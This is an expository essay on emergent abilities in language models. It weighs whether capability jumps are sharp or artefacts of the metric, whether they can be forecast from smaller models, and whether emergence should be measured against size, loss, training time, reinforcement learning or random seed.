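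Errors don't compound over a long answer in multiple-choice questions, so sharp jumps on them need a different explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the grade for a question flips from 0 to 1 as soon as the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other. This explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions, and it jumps only if many of them flip at about the same scale. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 6 tasks with high breakthroughness with 12 that improved linearly. On the breakthrough tasks, performance rose steeply once perplexity on held-out text dropped below 8, and in the two largest models the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

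The Brier score has also given conflicting results. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied it to MMLU and to C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same loss. A continuous metric removed the jumps in LaMDA but not those on MMLU and C-Eval, so switching metrics does not always produce a smooth curve.

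Some jumps involve only a single token. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. This happened during training, not across model sizes. Zhao and colleagues likewise found separate clusters of successful and failed runs under continuous metrics.

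### Which metric matters?

Wei also replies that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether the model can add. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

Rogers and Luccioni answer that this leaves open whether the jump reveals anything special about language models or is just a property of the metric. Simple image networks show the same jumps, after all. Both sides can be right because they describe different abilities. The jump is real if "addition" means producing completely correct sums, which exact match measures directly, but the same models improved gradually if it means getting digits right.

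### Too few models

Rogers and Luccioni consider the shortage of data points an even bigger problem. Developers commonly built models with 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters, and a series with sizes in between would likely show a smooth transition. The shortage also limits the evidence against sharpness, since Schaeffer and colleagues had only four GPT-3 models to show that token edit distance improves smoothly.

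Wei grants that a model with one extra parameter won't suddenly master a task. He argues that a curve that is flat up to some size and then rises is still notable, even if the rise is smooth up close. He also defends the logarithmic axis because developers increase model size by multiplication, as with PaLM, where each model is about eight times the size of the one before.

The claim that an ability appears sharply is true or false only once we specify a metric, a low and a high score, and the largest factor of scale within which the score must rise from one to the other. Checking the claim also requires models close enough in size. For example, GPT-3's exact-match score on addition passed both 10% and 50% somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the rise took an increase in size of at most a factor of about 13, and possibly much less. We can therefore say that the score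 rose within a factor of 20, but not whether it rose within a factor of 2.

The trivia scores, the standard example of smooth improvement, crossed 10% between 125 million and 350 million parameters and 50% between 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion. The rise from 10% to 50% therefore took between an eightfold and a 54-fold increase in parameters. Addition probably rose more sharply, but its range overlaps with that of trivia, so eight models are too few to prove it by this criterion.

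## Must an emergent ability be unpredictable, and to whom?

Schaeffer and colleagues treat sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities. The two properties often occur together, because a sudden change is hard to predict, but neither implies the other. Water, for example, boils suddenly but at a predictable temperature.

### What follows from a flat curve

The 2022 paper's inference from "not present in smaller models" to "cannot be predicted" is sound for a forecaster who only extends a flat line of scores. But Wei and colleagues also make the stronger claims that some tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time", in their introduction, and that a phase transition is a change nobody would have foreseen "by examining smaller-scale systems". Neither claim follows from a flat curve, because researchers can do more than read a model's score. They can also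 give it the same problem 100,000 times, train it a little further on the task, or look at its internal components, and they have since made successful forecasts in all three ways. Still, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people read the 2022 paper as evidence against forecasting in general.

Wei and colleagues also use "unpredictable" in another sense. They say that nobody explicitly put the few-shot tasks into pretraining, and that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that models can do. In this sense, an ability can surprise people because nobody thought to ask about it.

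### Predictable to whom?

Ganguli and colleagues compare the smooth fall of loss to seasonal averages, and performance on a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict. How predictable the weather is also depends on the forecaster. Someone with satellite data can predict tomorrow's rain, someone looking out of the window may not be able to, and neither can predict rain on a given day next year.

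The same goes for abilities. Let $a(s)$ again be a model's score at scale $s$, and let $\hat a_k(s)$ be the forecast that a particular method produces from particular information about models no larger than $s/k$. The ability is predictable by that method, from that information, at a lead of $k$, if

$$|\hat a_k(s) - a(s)| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest error one is willing to accept. One success could be luck, so the method should pass this test repeatedly. "Unpredictable" without further detail leaves out the method, the information and the lead, and changing any of them can reverse the verdict.

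Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple trend in the loss on only 18 (39%). On the others it was noisy, got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no trend. But the pattern for some tasks depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, rose and fell in one group's models and followed a clean trend in another's. The groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across models with similar losses, but a clearer trend appeared across models with a wider range of losses, so the forecaster only needed more information.

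These results also show that unpredictability is not sufficient for emergence. A score that fluctuates is hard to predict, but no new ability has appeared.

Forecasters can also improve. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, in which participants in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. The forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. The forecasters had a harder task than someone reading a scaling curve, since they also had to guess how large a model companies would train.

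Even knowing a model's scale may not be enough to predict its abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, but also that later training stages can shift accuracy substantially without extra pretraining compute. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) presents a method that uses transcripts from nearly solved benchmarks to forecast capabilities about half a year ahead. The method underestimated the mathematical abilities of the reasoning models of early 2025.

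A forecast also has to come before the result. The smooth metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic explain the jumps well, but CSET notes that researchers developed them only after seeing the jumps. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in the sense that the critique gives no way to tell which metrics will jump, or when.

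### Three forecasts from smaller models

The best-known advance forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It registered the forecasts before training finished. The method assumes that, averaged over a set of problems $P$, the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute $C$:

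$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

(Here $k$ is a fitted constant, not the lead.) A smooth law of this kind can produce a steep rise. Suppose the left side halves whenever compute grows tenfold. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute will solve it in about 3%, 18% and 42%. A forecaster who has measured the first few rates can work out the rest, but not if every measurement so far is zero.

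For this reason OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It divided the others into six groups by difficulty and showed the result for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least once in many attempts, so whether it forecast an emergent ability depends on whether one counts a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries as having the ability.

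Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a way to measure very low success rates. They let a model attempt a problem until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times, and divide the number of successes by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. From models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would pass 5.987% of the time on HumanEval. The actual figure was 5.990%. The prediction was very accurate, but it did not extrapolate far. They trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model used for the prediction.

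The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found one that does. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining, that were still at or near chance on a task. Then they finetuned them, meaning that they trained them further on examples of that task. After finetuning, scores began to rise at an earlier point in pretraining, and the more examples the models saw, the earlier this happened. The team fitted a curve to the shift:

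$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$E$ is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, $D$ is the number of finetuning examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. To forecast what would happen without finetuning, they extrapolated the curve down to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

They tested this on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the loss at which larger models actually began to improve. The lead varied by task:

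| Ability forecast | What the forecasters measured in smaller models | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's coding | Success rate over many attempts | At least 1,000× |
| Coding in a 2.4-billion-parameter model | Success rate over up to 100,000 attempts | About 2.6× |
| MMLU | Scores after finetuning | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | Scores after finetuning | 3.9× |
| CoLA | Scores after finetuning | 2.3× |
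| CommonsenseQA | Scores after finetuning | 1.9× |

An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size, because loss changes slowly with scale. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a harder set of programming problems, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take a model with around 325 billion parameters, with a possible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model above 70 billion.

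Snell and colleagues measured scale by loss because models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this holds as long as the training data stay the same, even for abilities that are hard to predict. So a developer may be able to predict that two models will be equally capable without knowing in advance what either can do.

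### Sharp or smooth, foreseen or not

Sharpness and predictability can occur in all four combinations.

| | Someone forecast it | Nobody forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Copying repeated patterns, in small networks | Three-digit addition in GPT-3, scored by exact match |
| Smooth | GPT-4's coding, on a logarithmic measure | Predicting whether defendants will reoffend |

The copying example comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, a model with this ability predicts B. The ability appears abruptly in training. In the public Pythia models, the advantage a model gets from repetition rose from 0.02 to 9.7 (in units of loss) while the amount of training text roughly doubled.

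Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed and monitored an internal component that attends to the previous token, which is known to form before copying appears. Copying appeared a median of 975 steps after this component formed, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and tested it on new runs. Copying appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

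The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. It predicted copying in all ten runs where copying could not develop. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms. The method shows that an abrupt change can be predictable, although the networks are tiny and it works only for an ability whose precursor researchers already know from watching that ability appear before.

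In the opposite case, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% in the largest model, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. The models' errors also showed racial biases similar to those of COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this, and chose the task to show that a harmful ability can develop unnoticed. However, nobody had tried to forecast this ability, and someone who had tested the smaller models might well have predicted it.

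Hu and colleagues offer a better candidate for an improvement that is smooth but hard to forecast. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose smoothly but increasingly outpaced the usual scaling law, which they call "accelerated emergence". A forecaster who fitted the usual law to small models would underestimate how well larger models do. But they fitted curves to these tasks only after the fact, so they have not shown that a better forecasting method would fail.

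### A thousandth of the compute, or half

In his 2023 reply to critics, Wei argued that emergent abilities are distinctive because they are so hard to predict from smaller models. He saw a "night and day" difference between GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, and other behaviours that can't be predicted even from models with half the compute.

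Rogers and Luccioni object that Wei's comparison is unfair. OpenAI knew in advance which evaluation it wanted to predict and optimised for predictable scaling, whereas nobody had planned the BIG-bench evaluations with forecasting in mind. The two cases therefore differ in method and available information as well as in the ability being predicted. OpenAI confirms much of this, describing predictable scaling as a large focus of the GPT-4 project, and it restricted its coding forecast to problems on which the method could work.

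But the objection doesn't show that the same effort would have made every ability predictable. OpenAI says that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task where a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had tried to forecast the reversal. Snell and colleagues did choose their targets and design a method for them, but they still describe their fourfold lead as far short of OpenAI's thousandfold one.

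The fairest comparison would apply one method to both kinds of ability in the same models. Hu and colleagues came close with their second series of models. Their forecasts were about 3% too high for coding and about 19% too high for Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task that researchers often cite as emergent. This fits Wei's view that emergent abilities are harder to forecast, but the difference is not dramatic. The evidence is also weak because the 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded on Emoji Movie only 0.26% of the time, so the forecast didn't cover the steep part of the curve.

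Wei's contrast probably holds between abilities that small models never show in ordinary testing and abilities they show occasionally. Its size is unclear because forecasters have worked much more on the second kind.

### Can an ability stop being emergent?

If unpredictability is part of the definition, GPT-3's addition would stop being emergent once someone found a reliable way to forecast it from smaller versions of the model. The number of emergent abilities would shrink whenever forecasting improved, even if no model changed, and careless forecasters would find more of them than careful ones. An ability could also be emergent to the public but not to the company that built the model. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the method behind its GPT-4 predictions, so outsiders could not have made them.

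One could avoid this by fixing the prediction method, for example as extending the curve of past scores. Addition then stays unpredictable whatever anyone discovers later, but calling it unpredictable adds almost nothing to saying that the curve was flat. Or one could require that no possible method would work. Some philosophers define emergence by unexpectedness, and a few by impossibility of prediction, but listing the methods that have failed so far could not show that predicting a language model's abilities is impossible. A definition based on what people expected at the time would be easier to apply, but it would make the reoffending task emergent merely because nobody had looked.

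Ana, who defines emergence as presence at scale, can say that addition emerged whether or not anyone predicted it. Most research on forecasting implicitly uses her definition. Berti and colleagues report that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable, which would be a contradiction if "emergent" meant "unpredictable". But her definition drops the suggestion of surprise, which is a large part of why policymakers became interested in emergence, so a safety team told that an ability is emergent learns nothing about how much warning it will get.

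That drawback seems acceptable, because she can report the warning separately and more exactly. She can say that finetuning smaller models shows when MMLU scores will rise if those models used about a quarter of the compute at which the rise occurs, but not if they used much less. A developer can plan around that statement, but not around "MMLU is unpredictable", which has been false since 2024 for anyone able to finetune the smaller models.

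## Does emergence happen across model sizes, training time or random seeds?

Any claim that an ability emerges must specify the variable along which it goes from absent to present, and the choice of variable can determine whether the ability counts as emergent. For the rise in MMLU scores, Wei and colleagues identified the amount of training compute at which it occurred, while Snell and colleagues predicted the pretraining loss at which it would begin. Researchers have also used the number of steps in a single training run, the amount of later reinforcement learning, and the number of attempts a model gets at a problem. Some have held all of these fixed and changed only the random seed.

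### Parameters, compute and perplexity

Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training compute, and their plots against parameters have similar shapes because most developers increased the two roughly in proportion. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models are an exception. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took a similar amount of compute, because it was trained on more text. The 2022 paper lists 26 MMLU topics as emerging in Gopher and 30 in Chinchilla. The compute threshold is 5 × 10²³ FLOP for both models, but the parameter threshold is 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla.

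Neither training compute nor parameter count measures how much a model learned from its training. Wei and colleagues therefore also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This plot looked much like the one against compute, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated for Gopher and Chinchilla. The researchers warned that this correlation might not last, since a model that can look things up in a database, for example, may predict text well with few parameters and little compute. They concluded that one should probably view emergence as a function of "many correlated variables".

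### Replacing size with loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, makes loss the defining variable. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If $L$ is the loss and a score of 0 stands for chance level, the score on an emergent ability is

$$a(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

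where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ increases as the loss falls. The formula is stricter than the verbal definition, which, like the one from 2022, would count even trivia as emergent.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested versions saved during training on 12 benchmarks. Scores improved from the start on eight of them, including TriviaQA. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. When scores were plotted against loss, the three sizes were indistinguishable. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, largely fell on the same curves, but they stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks that showed emergence, so their results cover only the flat part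 of those curves.

A loss threshold implies a size threshold. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants and $L_\infty$ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that much text. Setting $L(N)$ equal to $\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the size at which the ability appears:

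$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

More training text lowers $L_\infty$, which widens the gap to $\eta$ and makes $N^*$ smaller. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1/3, doubling the gap would cut $N^*$ by a factor of eight. If there were so little text that $L_\infty$ was above $\eta$, no model would be large enough. The effect of training text on $N^*$ helps explain why Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

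### Where loss and ability come apart

Later experiments give limited support for using loss to track emergence. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger networks needed fewer training examples to learn to recall earlier parts of a sequence, but all sizes learned this at about the same loss, except the smallest network in one setting. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve of benchmark performance against loss. For benchmarks on which small models score near chance, though, the curve plots how well models predicted the right answer rather than their accuracy, so it can't show whether accuracy has a threshold.

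The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses are not directly comparable between models that use different training texts or split text into tokens differently. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that models with different architectures perform similarly on test tasks if they have similar losses on the same training data, but that this relation changes when the data changes. The training algorithm can also matter. In *Nexus* (2026), a different method of adjusting the parameters improved benchmark results at nearly the same pretraining loss.

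In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training Meta's Llama 2 models on Basque text, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. The models' original training data contained almost no Basque.

| Model | Further training | Perplexity on Basque text | Accuracy on Basque tests |
|---|---|---|---|
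| 7 billion parameters | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| 13 billion parameters | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

The larger model trained on Basque alone predicted Basque text slightly better than the one trained on Basque and English, but did much worse on the tests. In the smaller model, accuracy rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the training data included English, but never rose sharply without it. Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to the first few steps, when the model trained without English almost completely lost its ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Including English in the first tenth of training was enough to prevent this.

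This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who kept the training text fixed. But it means that models can be meaningfully compared by loss only if they have similar training histories, which rules out most comparisons between different companies' models.

### Steps within one training run

In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, counts as emergent along one variable and not along another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as the difference in a model's loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared within a short window early in training. Afterwards, however, the difference was about the same in two-layer models as in one with 13 billion parameters. In-context learning in this sense emerges over training steps but not over model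 sizes, unless the series begins with a one-layer model. (The term also covers solving new tasks from examples in the prompt. GPT-3's addition is an ability of that kind, and it did depend on size.)

A definition based on training time also needs a rule for deciding when the ability emerged. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues, counts a capability as emerged if the right next token is the model's top choice at the end of training, and dates it to the first saved version where the right token is the top choice. This works if models don't lose capabilities they have gained, and Baherwani and colleagues checked that theirs did not. But in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) saw benchmark accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in four of the five model sizes they trained, so an ability could be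 present halfway through a run and absent at the end.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reasoning models acquire much of their skill after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The number of parameters stays the same, so a definition based on model size cannot describe an ability that appears at this stage.

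In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters programming puzzles in a language they had invented. The model initially failed even with 128 attempts at each puzzle. Rewarding only fully correct programs did not help, because no attempt earned a reward. The team therefore first rewarded programs for each test case they passed, then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs once the model occasionally produced one. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

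The number of attempts is another possible variable, since it measures inference compute, the computation a model uses when answering. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 72% of the time, though something still has to pick out the right answer. Sun and colleagues cite sceptics who found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models on a single attempt, but that the originals caught up when given many. Such an ability counts as emerging over training only if the number of attempts is small, because the original model already has it when allowed hundreds. The puzzles are a counterexample up to 128 attempts, but it is unknown whether the original model would have solved any of them if given a million.

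In pretraining, an all-or-nothing score affects only what researchers see of a model's progress, but when the score is used as the training reward, it also slows that progress. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that training moves from shorter to longer problems through long plateaus of near-zero reward, each followed by a rapid rise. While success is rare, most rewards come from lucky guesses, which carry little information about how to improve.

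### Hundreds of runs at each size

Most of the curves described so far contain one run per model, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of networks at each size that differed only in random seed. In their main experiment, small networks learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on numbers with 40. To make this feasible, the networks wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, with markers to help line up the digits. The team varied the number of layers and the width separately, and trained 200 networks at each size. A similar experiment on counting used 250 seeds per size.

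At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could add the longer numbers and one of networks that mostly could not. This explains how the same experiment can produce a jump or a smooth curve. If the run at one size comes from the failing cluster and the run at the next size from the successful cluster, the curve jumps. If all of them come from the same gradually improving cluster, it looks smooth. In the counting experiment, seed 93 produced the curve with the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the most linear one, with the same data and settings. (The seed numbers have no significance, because the same number gives unrelated starting values to networks of different sizes.)

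The most common score jumped at a certain size. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the long sums right increased gradually, as did the average score of those runs, except that highly successful runs appeared suddenly between two layers and three. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the smallest size at which a network can learn the task. When they varied width instead, the minimum was two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) per layer. Most runs began to succeed only at sizes above these minimums.

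The clusters might have been a product of exact-match scoring, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \, \ell(x_i)$$

For each answer $x$ in the test set $X$, the score takes the loss $\ell$ on the token the network predicted worst, then averages these losses over all answers. It uses the worst token because errors are rare even in failing networks, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The score has no cut-off that could make it jump, but the addition runs still formed clusters.

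A larger network can be less likely to succeed. In the counting experiment, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The initial fall happened because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

### From toy networks to a language model

Because training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. They reinitialised the final attention layer and the output layer, replacing the learned values with random ones. They then trained the whole model again on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

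When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or better. Guessing would score about 25%, so runs near 0% weren't giving valid answers. The clusters differ mainly in whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format, and only runs well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably scored about 25% or more at 10%, and its runs split into clusters only at lower shares of MMLU questions.

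The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that there was only one cluster (p < 0.001). By contrast, the training loss of the 80 runs formed one smooth cluster. This is a problem for a definition based on loss, because it suggests that models with almost the same training loss, size and data can differ in whether they have the ability.

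Reinitialisation is an imperfect substitute for training from scratch and could mislead in either direction. All 80 runs start with the same lower layers from a single pretraining run, so the experiment leaves out random variation in how a model first learns language and facts, which would make the runs too similar. But the team also damaged a working model and then gave it too little data to recover fully, so a failure to relearn an answer format is weak evidence that a model would fail to learn it from trillions of tokens.

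Networks trained from scratch can also split into clusters. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 80 networks per setting learned to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network should move the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"). A network that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions were consistent with both rules. Most six-layer networks applied the right rule every time and some never did, whereas three-layer networks clustered around 70%. However, the sentences were artificial and the networks were tiny.

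For models trained on ordinary text, the best evidence comes from the Pythia models. van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. However, every model scored at chance on the harder benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't reveal differences in ability between seeds. Baherwani and colleagues tested single skills in Pythia models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Similar benchmark averages are therefore compatible with individual skills depending on the seed, but it is still unknown whether the seed matters for complex abilities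 in models a thousand times larger.

### Three thresholds for one ability

If success is partly random, "the size at which the ability emerges" can mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds, the size from which most runs succeed, or the size at which one particular series of runs jumps. Suppose that developers train models of five sizes, with the following chances of success:

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that a series with one run per size first succeeds here |
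|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 95% | 25.3% |

The last column is the chance of success at a size multiplied by the chances of failure at all smaller sizes. The ability emerges at size 2 if one successful run is enough, and at size 4 if most runs have to succeed. In a single series, it could emerge at any size from 2 to 5, or not at all. In about 18% of such series, a larger model would lack the ability after a smaller one had shown it. If the standard definition requires every larger model to have the ability, it would not count the ability as emergent in those series.

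The threshold for any success depends on the number of runs. At size 2, ten runs would all fail about 60% of the time, but 200 runs would almost never all fail. The threshold for typical success is less sensitive to the number of runs, but more than one size may qualify if the chance of success falls and rises again, as it did in the counting experiment. Published thresholds, such as 13 billion parameters for GPT-3's addition, each come from a single series of models.

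These results count against the view that each ability appears at a fixed scale. Every run below a minimum capacity failed, but above it two networks of the same size could differ completely. The results also count against the view that jumps are only artefacts of the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a finer metric can smooth a curve by revealing partial progress in the smaller models, but a finer metric cannot make a failed run resemble a successful one if the two really differ.

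Averages over many runs may still show gradual improvement. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of publicly ranked models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size, as one would expect if the chance of success rises gradually. However, the models also differed in training data and methods, and averaging over those differences would blur even a fixed threshold.

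## Is an ability emergent because nobody trained for it?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines behaviour as emergent whenever nobody built it in. Its example is GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from its prompt, which it describes as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Unlike the definitions so far, this one doesn't require comparing models that differ in size, training time or random seed.

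"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" presents abilities that nobody trained for as the latest step in a long trend. Programmers once wrote out how a computer should do a task. In machine learning, an algorithm infers the method from examples. In deep learning, the network also finds the useful features of raw data, such as the pixels of an image. In models like GPT-3, whole functions develop that nobody specified. On this account, emergence is a matter of degree, and every trained system has some.

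### Was few-shot learning a surprise?

Saying that nobody trained for an ability is different from saying that nobody anticipated it, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper casts doubt on both claims. The ability to learn from a prompt may have surprised people outside OpenAI, but Brown and colleagues wrote that it might plausibly improve strongly with scale, since loss did, and that they trained GPT-3 to test this hypothesis. They already knew of a weak version in GPT-2, which answered only 4% of the questions in one benchmark correctly.

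OpenAI did not train GPT-3 separately on few-shot prompts. However, Brown and colleagues point out that a single document sometimes contains the same small task several times. For example, if a document lists French words with their English translations, a model that infers the pattern from the earlier entries will predict the later ones better and get a lower loss. Pretraining therefore rewarded something very like few-shot learning, although nobody had arranged the text for that purpose.

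### Six readings and their problems

Rogers and Luccioni found four uses of "emergent" in research on language models, and they object to all of them. They split the use that concerns training into two versions.

| A property is emergent if | Objection |
|---|---|
| the model has it without explicit training | This can mean either of the next two things |
| the model saw no relevant training data | Nobody has shown this for any property |
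| the developers did not know the relevant data were there | Training then merely reveals what is on the web |
| the model learned it in pretraining | This is what training is for, so "learned" would do |
| smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Some small models manage with extra help, and large ones can absorb more test-like data |
| it appears sharply and unpredictably | The metric may create the jump, and there are too few model sizes to tell |

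ChatGPT could produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many game transcripts are online. If this ability counts as emergent because OpenAI had not thought about the transcripts, then "emergent" describes OpenAI's knowledge of its data.

The objection about test-like data is weaker against Wei and colleagues' definition, which doesn't specify where an ability comes from. It therefore also covers an ability that a large model has only because it could memorise more examples.

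Rogers and Luccioni argue that anyone who claims a property did not come from the data must show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's outputs. Outsiders cannot do this for a company's secret data, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method for open data either. Writing new test questions doesn't solve the problem, because they may closely resemble old ones. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmark's own training set.

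They are right about who has to provide the evidence, since "not learned from data" is a claim about the data. But no ability of a trained network could meet that standard, because a model that had seen nothing relevant to addition, not even digits, could not read the question. One can ask instead how far an ability goes beyond the training examples. Searching GPT-3's training data for the addition problems it was tested on, for example, ruled out memorised answers but not learning from other sums. Similarly, a child who solves new sums after practising different ones has understood something, but nobody would say the child was never taught to add.

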